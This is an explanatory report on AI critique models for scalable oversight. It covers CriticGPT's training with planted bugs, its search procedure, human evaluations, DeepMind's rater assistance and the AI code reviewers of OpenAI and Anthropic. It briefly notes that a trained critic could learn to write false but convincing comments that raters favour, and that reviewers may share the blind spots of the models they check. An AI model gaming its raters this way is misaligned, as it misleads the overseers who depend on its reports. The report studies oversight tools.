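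The researchers concluded that a naive two-step debate would probably work less well on this task than ordinary training on raters' judgements. One likely reason is that a helpful critique can still be trivial. One critique complained that a summary about Noël Oakeshott's family didn't name her children. It scored 0.95 for helpfulness, and a rater agreed that it was helpful. Scoring critiques for severity might have worked better, but the researchers had not trained a model to do that. This result led them to think that debate could be harder to get working at first than recursive reward modelling.

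### Finding flaws and rating answers

RLHF uses critiques only indirectly, since the reward model learns from raters' comparisons of answers. Saunders and colleagues had begun by testing critiques on such comparisons. They treated the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the truth and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced a small one that could have been chance. Raters compared answers faster with assistance, but the experiment needed so much rating work that the researchers dropped it and asked raters to look for flaws instead.

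The published results are therefore much better evidence that critiques help people notice flaws than that they make ratings more accurate. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9, but nobody knew the correct ratings, so the fall doesn't show whether accuracy improved. Saunders and colleagues list this lack of ground truth among the main limits of their work. Raters agreed on only about 75% of comparisons, both of answers and of critiques, and a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

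The task was also easy, since a person could evaluate a summary in about ten minutes. That left little room for critiques to help, and success might not carry over to work that people struggle to judge. For some hard questions, a critique may be no easier to check than the answer. A critique of a plan to solve climate change, for example, could depend on economic forecasts that are as difficult to check as the plan. The approach also assumes that a model can put the problem into words, and Saunders and colleagues thought that getting models to do this might be a core difficulty of alignment.

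The training method also limited the models, because a model that imitates raters' critiques is unlikely to write one that no rater would have thought of, and raters need those critiques most. Saunders and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve on imitation, and McAleese and colleagues used it to train CriticGPT on code from real requests to ChatGPT.

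## How was CriticGPT trained, and did it help people judge code?

CriticGPT helped people write better reviews of code, but it is much less certain that it helped them judge code more accurately. OpenAI tested this directly in only one published experiment, on hard competition problems, and found no significant effect.

McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because people can check complaints about code more objectively than those about open-ended conversation. Code was also a practical choice, because buggy code from assistants was already a problem for users and OpenAI planned to have an AI system do much of its alignment research, which would involve a lot of programming. Almost all the material came from requests and answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and cut each one down to its largest block of code.

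### Planting the bugs

Most of the training examples began with a rater inserting a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written. The rater then wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

Suppose a function uses `readings[-7:]` to select the last seven daily readings in a list, then averages them. A rater could change this to `readings[-7:-1]`. The function would still run and return a plausible number, but it would leave out the most recent day. The rater would explain that the average covers six days instead of seven and is always a day out of date.

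The rule that a critic should miss each bug in at least one of three attempts was fairly weak. A critic that catches a bug half the time will catch it in all three attempts only one time in eight, so the bug usually qualifies. Even a bug that the critic catches 90% of the time qualifies about 27% of the time. The rule therefore mainly screens out bugs that the critic finds almost every time.

The dataset was small by the standards of language models. McAleese and colleagues give its size in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Dividing the totals by the average lengths gives about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. They describe the tampered examples as the large majority of the training data, but by this calculation only about 56% of the answers were tampered with. Raters judged roughly 45,000 model-written critiques.

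### Rating four critiques

The rater who planted a bug then compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was the rater's own explanation, which the researchers called the gold critique. For each critique the rater answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the planted bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
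| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned all |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | Worst | Best |

Separate questions are necessary because one critique can have both good and bad parts. In one published sample, CriticGPT reviewed a pair of functions that encrypt and decrypt a string. It correctly objected that the second function returns raw bytes instead of text. It also complained that the first function doesn't handle input that isn't a string, although the task specified a string. If the bytes error were the described bug, a rater would probably score this critique highly on the first question and also report a nitpick.

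Raters had to explain their scores, and more experienced raters checked a sample of the work. Raters tended to score their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, but they occasionally marked a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive than their own, even though they had planted the bug themselves.

Only the last question, on overall quality, supplied the training signal. Raters were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, but each rater had to decide how much weight to give each quality.

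### Why plant bugs at all?

McAleese and colleagues expected several problems with skipping the tampering and asking raters to compare critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers. Many ordinary answers have no serious flaw, so a critic would learn little from them. When an answer does have one, the rater may not know about it and so can't tell that a critique missed it. A critique may also make an obscure claim that the rater can't check, and a rater unsure of the substance may choose a critique for its style.

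A planted bug gives raters a known error to check critiques against. Someone who has just changed `[-7:]` to `[-7:-1]` can see at once which critiques mention the missing day. To test whether this made ratings more consistent, the researchers measured how often two raters preferred the same critique in a pair. Raters often disagreed about critiques of ordinary answers with low ratings, but they agreed significantly more when the code had a planted bug and a description of it.

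The team also trained critics without any tampered examples. With the same amount of training, these critics did far worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a reward model that guided the critics poorly. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the rest because GPT-4 did the scoring. The critics did so badly that the team skipped human evaluation.

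Raters know that a planted bug is real, so they can easily reward a critic for finding it. But knowing about that bug doesn't help them judge whether the critic's other comments are true, so the method provides a firm reference for recall but not for precision. This is consistent with raters agreeing less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had caught the planted bug. The lack of a reference for precision may be one reason CriticGPT still hallucinated bugs quite often after training.

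Planting bugs also affected which ones the critic reported. The trained critic did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that raters had seldom planted.

### From rankings to a trained critic

The remaining steps follow the RLHF recipe, with critiques in place of answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm, adjusted the critic using the reward model's scores. It limits how much a single update can change the critic, which helps keep training stable.

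Unlike the 2022 critics, which imitated people, CriticGPT could learn to write critiques that no rater had written. It could also learn to write whatever raters liked, including false but convincing comments.

The reward model was trained on all the critique comparisons and as much ordinary ChatGPT data as the computing budget allowed. PPO then trained the critic only on requests for critiques.

### Making the critic look further

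After this training, CriticGPT had become cautious. Its critiques were more precise than ChatGPT's, but they could miss more of the serious problems in naturally flawed code. The researchers attribute this partly to the training and partly to the smaller amount of computing power that CriticGPT had received. They made up for it with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time the critic reviews an answer:

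1. The program inserts the characters that open a quotation in CriticGPT's format. The critic has to quote part of the answer and comment on it, and it writes four alternative continuations (n = 4).
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two (k = 2).
3. The program removes the end of each critique if the last paragraph quotes nothing, as with a closing remark that "these issues must be addressed". It opens another quotation, and the critic writes four continuations of each critique.
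4. The scoring and continuing repeat until there have been four rounds (d = 4).
5. The program compares the critiques from every round and selects the one with the highest final score.

The first round produces four critiques. Each of the three later rounds produces eight, because the critic continues each of two critiques in four ways. The total is n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

The final score is the reward model's score plus a bonus for length:

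final score = reward + length modifier × number of highlights

A highlight is a quoted passage with its comment. The reward model learned a fixed balance between thoroughness and accuracy from the raters. The length modifier lets developers change that balance without retraining the critic.

The following invented example shows how. A program has four real bugs, and the search has produced three critiques of it.

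| | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Real bugs reported | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hallucinated bugs | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Final score with modifier 0 | **1.5** | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Final score with modifier 0.3 | 2.1 | **2.2** | 2.0 |
| Final score with modifier 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | **3.2** |

With a modifier of 0, the program selects A, which makes no false claims but finds only half the bugs. At 0.3 it selects B. At 0.5 it selects C, which finds every bug, but a third of its comments are false. It switches from A to B at 0.25 and from B to C at 0.4, where the bonus for two more highlights equals the loss of reward.

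McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five highlights per critique, and used the setting with four for most of their results. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they were less precise than the trained critic's at every setting, so the search and the training evidently both helped.

The procedure can force a critic that would have stopped after two comments to make a third, whether or not there is another problem to report. The only safeguard against a needless comment is the reward model, which can give the longer critique a lower score, but it was trained on ratings from people who often disagreed about what counted as a nitpick.

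### How OpenAI compared critics with people

OpenAI also asked raters from the pool that worked on ChatGPT to write critiques, so that it could compare the critics with human reviewers. The raters reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals, and decline tasks, which they did 4% of the time.

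The researchers used two sets of code. One contained planted bugs that they had held back from training. The other contained naturally occurring bugs, from answers that a rater had marked down during ChatGPT's training while pointing out a clear problem. The planted bugs favoured the critic because they resembled its training examples and were harder for people to find. They were also more severe on average. The natural bugs were real ChatGPT mistakes, but they favoured human reviewers because a person had already noticed each one.

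Other raters then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They saw a description of the known bug, and no one rated their own work. The table shows how often raters preferred the first critique in each pair on overall quality, with ties counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Type of bug | Preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unassisted person | Natural | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
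| Person with CriticGPT against an unassisted person | Natural | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Model-written critique against an unassisted person | Planted | Over 80% | |

The intervals extend only about one standard error on each side, so they are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. All three would still exclude 50% if their width were doubled to cover roughly the 95% range. The preferences are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are moderate. On natural bugs, raters preferred the unassisted person's critique or judged the two equal more than a third of the time.

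Two of the results round to 63% and are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract reports a 63% preference rate for model-written critiques over human ones, while OpenAI's announcement reports 63% for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

The researchers also converted such preferences to Elo scores, the rating scale used in chess. If two critics have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). On this scale, a preference rate of 62.8% is a lead of about 90 points and 80% is a lead of about 240, so the advantage over people was much larger on planted bugs.

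Training on planted bugs can't fully explain that difference, because ChatGPT, which had no such training, also caught many more planted bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and found three main causes of people's poor results. The most important was that people made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and the difficulty of some of the bugs. The researchers thought one could surely find people who would beat the models, but the raters in the test were typical of those who trained ChatGPT.

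### What the training was worth

A simpler way to find more bugs is to use a larger model. The researchers trained critics of several sizes and measured how bug detection improved with the computing power used in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Extending this trend, they estimated that ChatGPT would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT ran without its search procedure.

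This comparison used planted bugs, which gave CriticGPT an advantage because it was trained on bugs of that kind, and the researchers call the extrapolation naive. On natural bugs, the trained critic without the search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, so the factor of 30 isn't a general measure of how much the training helped.

However, the production version of ChatGPT was trained with much more data and compute. For a fairer comparison, the team trained another model on a portion of the ordinary ChatGPT data, for about as long as CriticGPT. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this model on natural bugs. Since the two models differed mainly in their training data, this is better evidence that learning from planted bugs carries over to real ones.

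### Did people and the critic work well together?

In the assisted condition, raters started with a form that OpenAI had filled in with CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add new ones. Raters often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

OpenAI's announcement says that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The experiment measured how often another rater preferred the assisted critique, so this result alone can't show that the assisted people understood the code any better. A rater who submitted CriticGPT's critique unchanged would have beaten an unassisted person 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the real assisted raters. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign in these figures that a person improved the critique overall.

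Answers to the form's individual questions show that assisted raters wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unassisted raters, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. Their critiques also contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. Assisted raters therefore removed some of CriticGPT's false comments without losing much of the real content.

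The researchers compared the teams of people and critics with the critic alone. Changing the search's length modifier produces a range of critics, and the more comprehensive ones are less accurate. The teams did better than every critic in this range, making fewer spurious claims at the same level of comprehensiveness. This is the paper's best evidence for keeping a person involved, and it supports the idea that people can often recognise a false complaint even when they wouldn't have found the real bug.

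The raters who compared critiques came from the same pool as those whose rankings had trained CriticGPT, so the evaluation partly measured how well the critic had learned this group's preferences. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a later study of models that look for errors in code, notes that the results reported for CriticGPT are preferences or per-critique comparisons. The later study reports a false-positive rate with every recall figure.

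### A less favourable experiment with developers

An independent experiment found less benefit from a similar kind of help. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs, into which the researchers had inserted 48 problems. There were three conditions:

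- The developer reviewed the program without help.
- The developer started from a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had simply asked for a detailed code review.
- The developer started from a review that described every inserted problem correctly. The researchers had written it themselves but presented it as automatic.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found more low-severity issues than developers working alone, but no more high-severity ones. They concentrated on the parts of the program the review mentioned and searched less elsewhere. They weren't faster or more confident. Even a perfect review didn't save time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

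These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's. Tufano and colleagues used an untrained critic and had only 24 reviews in each condition. Most of the inserted problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and a minority made it behave incorrectly. OpenAI's raters reviewed code with a known bug, and when they rated comprehensiveness, they were asked about clear and severe problems.

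Still, the experiment shows that a longer list of comments can fail to help with the bugs that matter most. It also raises the possibility that a ready-made critique discourages people from looking for anything it leaves out. OpenAI's preference results can't rule this out, and its finding that assisted raters seldom added comments is consistent with it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of newer review agents, still cites these findings as a reason not to trust automated reviews too much.

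### What does the 24% figure mean?

Raters had already caught every natural bug in the main evaluation. To look for mistakes that raters had missed, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of this data wasn't code, so the experiment also tested CriticGPT outside the subject it was trained on.

When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of the "flawless" answers, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the person judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. This figure covers only the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, not all the "flawless" answers.

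For comparison, the researchers report that when a second rater reviewed answers marked "flawless" without seeing a critique, the second rating was similarly poor in only 6% of cases. The 24% comes from answers selected because the critic had flagged a problem, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers without that selection, so the difference doesn't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding mistakes.

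The number of answers the critic flagged is missing. If it flagged 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, reviewers would confirm serious problems in 24% of those, which is 60 answers, or 6% of the 1,000. A second rater reading all 1,000 without help would also mark down about 60. If the critic flagged 500, reviewers would confirm serious problems in 120.

Even in the first case the critic would have been useful, because reviewers would have read only a quarter as many answers to find the same number of problems. This would have helped them choose which answers to read, which is different from helping them judge an answer. The researchers found another sign of this kind of usefulness when they ranked the answers with the reward model. Starting with the answers whose critiques scored highest made a reviewer more likely to find a problem and reduced the number of hallucinations.

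The two groups also differed in the reviewers' use of the critique. Some reviewers may have found a problem because the critique explained it, and others may have marked an answer down simply because they deferred to the critique. A fairer test would have given the same flagged answers to two groups of raters, one with the critiques and one without, and had an expert check the results. Still, reviewers judged that there were hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI had considered flawless.

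### Choosing the correct solution to competition problems

An experiment in the paper's appendix came closest to testing whether CriticGPT helped people judge code. It used programming competition problems, which come with tests that determine whether a solution works, so the researchers could measure whether raters were right without relying on anyone's opinion of a critique.

ChatGPT rarely solved the harder problems, so the team generated many attempts at each until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. They showed raters both solutions, each with a model's critique. The raters had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct and couldn't run the code.

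Raters with critiques did slightly better than those without, but the difference was not significant and could easily have been chance. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, whether or not raters had critiques.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test put the critics at a disadvantage. If ChatGPT needs 100 attempts to solve a problem once, finding the correct solution takes 100 times as much computing power as a single attempt, while the critic gets one attempt to find the error in a failed solution. The critics couldn't find the bugs under these conditions, and the team did not test whether more computing power would help.

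The critic was also an early version, about the size of GPT-4, and it didn't use the search procedure. The raters had less time and fewer tools than in the main experiments. The result is therefore a poor estimate of what the finished CriticGPT could do on everyday code. But people most need help with difficult tasks, and this is the only experiment in the paper that measured whether critiques led raters to correct decisions. The paper's positive results are about the quality of critiques, and they don't show that better critiques lead to better decisions.

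### Critics and discriminators

The 2022 experiments compared critiques with a model's own estimate of whether an answer was flawed, and on summaries the estimate did better. McAleese and colleagues revisited this comparison by training discriminators, models that read a program and estimate the probability that it is good. The training data included pairs of good and bad programs from several sources.

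The discriminators also helped check whether raters had left an obvious trace when they tampered with the code. Even a small model could have learned to recognise such a trace. Small discriminators struggled to tell tampered code from untouched code, and performance improved smoothly with size, which suggests that the raters left no obvious trace.

To compare discriminators with critics, the researchers took the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in around 54% of them. In general, the discriminator's scores didn't predict the critic's performance well. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator isn't enough to reveal the information a model has about a program, and they left the gap between discrimination and critique to future work.

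The 54% figure covers only cases that the researchers chose because the discriminator had failed on them. Almost any other method would look good in comparison, so the figure does not show that critics are better than discriminators. An overall comparison would also need the discriminator's results on cases where the critics failed. A critic that makes four comments has four chances to identify the bug, while the discriminator gives a single number. The critics missed the bug in the other 46% of cases, so both methods missed a considerable number of planted bugs.

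### The step that OpenAI did not test

The ideal test of CriticGPT would be to train one assistant on ratings from people with a critic and another on ratings from people without one, then compare the code the two assistants write. McAleese and colleagues did not run this test because of the cost. They would have had to repeat the whole process for each value of the length modifier to find the best setting.

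The CriticGPT researchers assumed that raters who catch more bugs will produce better training data. This is plausible, but they note that it could fail because a critic could give many raters the same wrong idea, whereas raters working alone make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. For example, if the critic regularly described a safe way of opening files as dangerous and raters believed it, the reward model would learn to penalise that code consistently, and the assistant would learn to avoid it. A smaller number of shared mistakes could do more damage than a larger number of unrelated ones.

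The code in the experiments was also short. The unmodified answers averaged 313 tokens and the tampered ones 396, which is perhaps 30 to 40 lines, and 95% of the tampered ones had no more than 660 tokens. Each was a single piece of code that the critic could read in full. CriticGPT couldn't open other files in a larger project or follow a bug from one file to another, and Trębacz and colleagues later described it as designed for simpler tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some tasks or answers may be so complex that even an expert with a model's help can't evaluate them correctly, and better tools might not remove that limit.

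## Which critique models are in use, and for what?

The critique models publicly known to be in everyday use are code reviewers, which comment on proposed changes to software. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one on all or nearly all of their own code and offer it to customers. CriticGPT was meant for human raters, but no laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed that its raters use a critic when they produce training data. Automatic checks that score outputs during training, with no human reader, are a separate use with different requirements.

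### Do raters use critics?

In June 2024, OpenAI was "beginning the work" of integrating models like CriticGPT into its rating pipeline and planned to scale up the research. By December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues considered CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment. Trębacz had helped build the model and co-written the 2024 announcement.

The 2024 plan and the 2025 remark may be about different jobs. The 2025 remark appears in a post about reviewing code for developers, just before a list of what the newer reviewer adds: reasoning, tool use, access to whole repositories, and targets for precision and speed. It could mean only that CriticGPT wasn't good enough for developers. OpenAI's raters may have used CriticGPT for a while, a successor that OpenAI never announced, or no critique model at all. There is no public sign that OpenAI completed the 2024 plan, but that is weak evidence that it didn't,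 because a company has little reason to publicise a change in its raters' software.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has studied the same idea under the name "rater assistance". In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) described an assistant that researches factual claims and writes a report for the rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) later reported results from an experiment, rather than a working pipeline, with raters recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Their paper, *Human-AI Complementarity*, treats widely deployed rater assistants as something in the future.

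### What did Google DeepMind's raters gain from help?

The raters had to decide whether a sentence from an answer by Gemini, Google's assistant, was accurate. Jain and colleagues had 1,918 such sentences, with reference labels from high-quality raters. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

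On the full set, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. The researchers then showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of raters to test whether it could still help people with these hard sentences.

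| What raters saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker's verdict was right | Accuracy when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing raters only the evidence raised their overall accuracy on the hard sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the fact-checker was right, but raters also accepted its mistakes, and the overall gain was not significant. Jain and colleagues call this acceptance of mistakes over-reliance.

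The version with reasoning and verdicts is the closest to a critique because it tells the rater what is wrong and why, while the evidence-only version leaves the rater to work that out. The comparison suggests that a critic's explanations can do harm when the critic is unsure, though checking facts differs from reviewing code.

The benefit of evidence alone is also uncertain. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unassisted group, so a p-value of 0.023 for one of them is modest support. By a later round, practice had raised the raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set to 82.7%. Evidence then made no significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made raters less accurate than they were without help. A laboratory's regular raters are probably more like these practised participants than the newcomers in the earlier rounds.

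The most accurate method, at 91.3%, used the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the other sentences to several raters who were shown evidence. Assisted raters who judged every sentence were more accurate than unassisted raters but no more accurate than the fact-checker alone. A laboratory with a fact-checker this good would therefore have reason to use raters only for the difficult cases.

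### How OpenAI's code reviewer works

Codex is OpenAI's agent for writing software, and the model behind it also reviews code. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which is a request to merge edits into a shared project, called a repository. Colleagues comment on the edits and approve or reject the request. An automated reviewer adds its comments in the same place. Trębacz said one reason for choosing code review as a form of oversight was that developers already trust this routine and don't have to learn a new one.

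Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes), perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. Reviewing only the diff is fast, but a change that looks harmless there can break something elsewhere. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, a post on OpenAI's developer site, imagines a one-line edit that renames a notification from "rawResponseItem/completed" to "rawResponseItem/done". The program still compiles, but the diff doesn't show that another OpenAI product, Codex Cloud, listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification.

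The Codex reviewer can open the other files in the repository and run the code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. They then trained a model specifically for code review, which improved the results further.

OpenAI compared versions by having software engineers judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given only the diff, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The specially trained reviewer made fewer comments that were wrong or unimportant. Trębacz cautioned that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they didn't maintain the code. Several times in her own work, she thought a comment was wrong and learned only after an hour's investigation that Codex was right. Evaluations of code reviewers therefore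 have the same problem that critics were supposed to solve, because the human judges may not recognize which comments are correct.

### When is a comment worth posting?

OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision. A developer who gets too many useless comments stops reading all of them, including the correct ones. According to OpenAI, engineers at Datadog, a software company that tried Codex, had often ignored earlier review tools because the suggestions were shallow or noisy.

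Trębacz and colleagues express the aim as a formula for the value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The developer has to check the comment whether or not it is right. A false alarm does additional harm only if it leads to further damage, such as an unnecessary change or a loss of trust in the reviewer.

Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is

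60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15.

This is positive when p is greater than 15/70, or about 21%. On average, a comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 20 minutes, while one with a 15% chance loses 4.5 minutes.

In general, the threshold is (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm). It varies greatly with the kind of problem, as these invented cases show.

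| Comment | Minutes saved if correct | Minutes to check | Further minutes lost if false | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| Bug that would cause an outage | 600 | 5 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Awkward style | 10 | 5 | 10 | 75% |
| Typing error in a private notebook | 3 | 5 | 10 | Never worth posting |
| Ordinary bug that takes an hour to check | 60 | 60 | 10 | Never worth posting |
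| Ordinary bug, where a false alarm makes people ignore later comments | 60 | 5 | 100 | 66% |

With the original figures, developers could receive three false comments for every correct one and still save a net 10 minutes, as long as they kept checking every comment. OpenAI evidently doubts that they would keep checking. The last row shows how a loss of trust justifies a much stricter reviewer.

The formula also implies that avoiding false alarms can leave real bugs unreported. If the reviewer has 100 suspicions that each have a 15% chance of being right, about 15 of them are real bugs. Under the original assumptions it should post none of them, because the 15 bugs would save 900 minutes and the developers would lose 1,350 minutes on checking and false alarms. When the reviewer posts nothing, the code may therefore still contain bugs that the reviewer suspected but was not confident enough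 to report.

The formula describes what OpenAI wants from the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues give no values for the costs and don't claim that the model calculates the formula before each comment. Developers can shift the balance through written instructions, which can ask for anything from every possible finding to only the most certain and serious ones.

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for companies that want to run the reviewer on their own systems, includes such instructions. The model is to report "only actionable issues" that the change itself introduces, and to avoid nitpicks unless they block understanding of the change. Each finding comes with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and usually a priority. The sample scripts post every finding the model reports, with its confidence score, and leave developers to judge how much weight to give it.

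### What OpenAI reports about its use

Trębacz and colleagues published these figures in December 2025:

- The reviewer reads every pull request inside OpenAI.
- In October 2025, it handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.
- When it leaves a comment, the author changes the code in response in 52.7% of cases.
- It comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version wrote entirely by itself. Authors act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests from people.
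- More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive.

These numbers show that the reviewer is widely used and that many developers find its comments worth acting on. All the numbers come from the company that sells the reviewer. The last figure covers only developers who chose to react, and developers who find a comment useless may ignore it.

The gap between 46% and 53% could arise because the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, perhaps because the reviewer and the author are the same underlying model and miss the same errors. People may also care less about improving code they didn't write, or use Codex for different kinds of work. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code but acknowledges that the two sets of pull requests may differ.

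Another test gives some reason for concern that the reviewer may miss the same bugs as the models that write code. The researchers gave the reviewer varying amounts of compute to find bugs that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's code. It found a large share of the serious ones even with a small fraction of the compute needed to write the code. But it consistently found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in model-written code, and its performance on model-written code fell faster as compute was reduced. The test couldn't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that people had missed, which matter most for oversight.

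### Developments in 2026

Srikanth reports that OpenAI's weekly number of pull requests more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026. Srikanth also describes a new feature that lets a team write its own review rules in a file called AGENTS.md inside the repository. In the example of the renamed notification, the reviewer follows a rule to look for changes to names beginning with "rawResponseItem/", so it can object to the edit and cite the rule.

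When the reviewer was given the rules in OpenAI's main test, it found 98% of the violations it was supposed to report, compared with 58.3% without the rules. The test also included acceptable changes that looked like violations. Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate for these, but mentions that broad rules easily produced noise.

The rules record what experienced colleagues already know. A reviewer that follows them applies this knowledge to every pull request, including those no expert has time to read. This is useful, but the original hope was that critics would point out flaws people couldn't find unaided.

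### Reviewers from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other steps try to filter out false positives and rank the remaining bugs by severity. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and the filter checks their findings against how the code behaves. Anthropic accepts an average wait of about 20 minutes, although OpenAI warns that developers will bypass a slow tool. A review typically costs $15 to $25. Anthropic offers the system to customers on its business plans as a research preview, an early release.

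Anthropic reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced the system. The 54% figure presumably includes the system's own comments, so the increase doesn't show that human reviewers have become more thorough. The system finds issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 lines, averaging 0.5.

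In one case, a one-line change to a live service would have broken its login system. Anthropic writes that such a change would normally be approved quickly, and that the engineer later admitted they wouldn't have caught the problem. Critics were meant to provide this kind of help, but one example a company chose for an announcement can't show how often it happens.

Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 52.7% because the two companies are measuring different things. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments, and developers change the code after 53, mark one as incorrect and ignore the other 46. A company could truthfully report either that developers acted on 53% of the comments or that they rejected only 1%. The reviewer's precision depends on how many of the 46 ignored comments were right, and on whether the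 53 changes fixed real problems.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) reports that AI assistance now helps to resolve more than 8% of code review comments at Google. The AI helps developers make the changes reviewers request, so the figure doesn't measure how well a model can find flaws.

### What does it prove that a developer acted on a comment?

A code change made after a review comment doesn't prove that the comment was right or that the change fixed the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) illustrates this with a function that reads a quantity and should report an error for zero and for negative numbers. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the developers then edit the code four times.

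| Edit | Effect | Has the problem gone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reformat the line | The function still accepts −3 | No |
| 2. Add a check for negative numbers | It rejects −3 but accepts 0 | Partly |
| 3. Move the check to another function and correct it | It rejects both | Yes |
| 4. Change that other function | It accepts 0 again | No |

A tool that counts a comment as resolved once the line has changed would close this one after the first edit. A tool that tests only the reviewer's example, −3, would close it after the second. Neither would detect that the bug returned after the fourth, because the first tool doesn't recheck closed comments and the function still passes the second tool's test by rejecting −3.

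Alenezi used small Python programs to simulate such histories for 441 review comments. When a problem was still present, the rule based on changed lines counted it as resolved 72.9% of the time. Alenezi built these histories to test the measures, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often this happens in real projects. Trębacz and colleagues don't explain how they matched code changes to comments, and their method may be more careful than the simulated rule.

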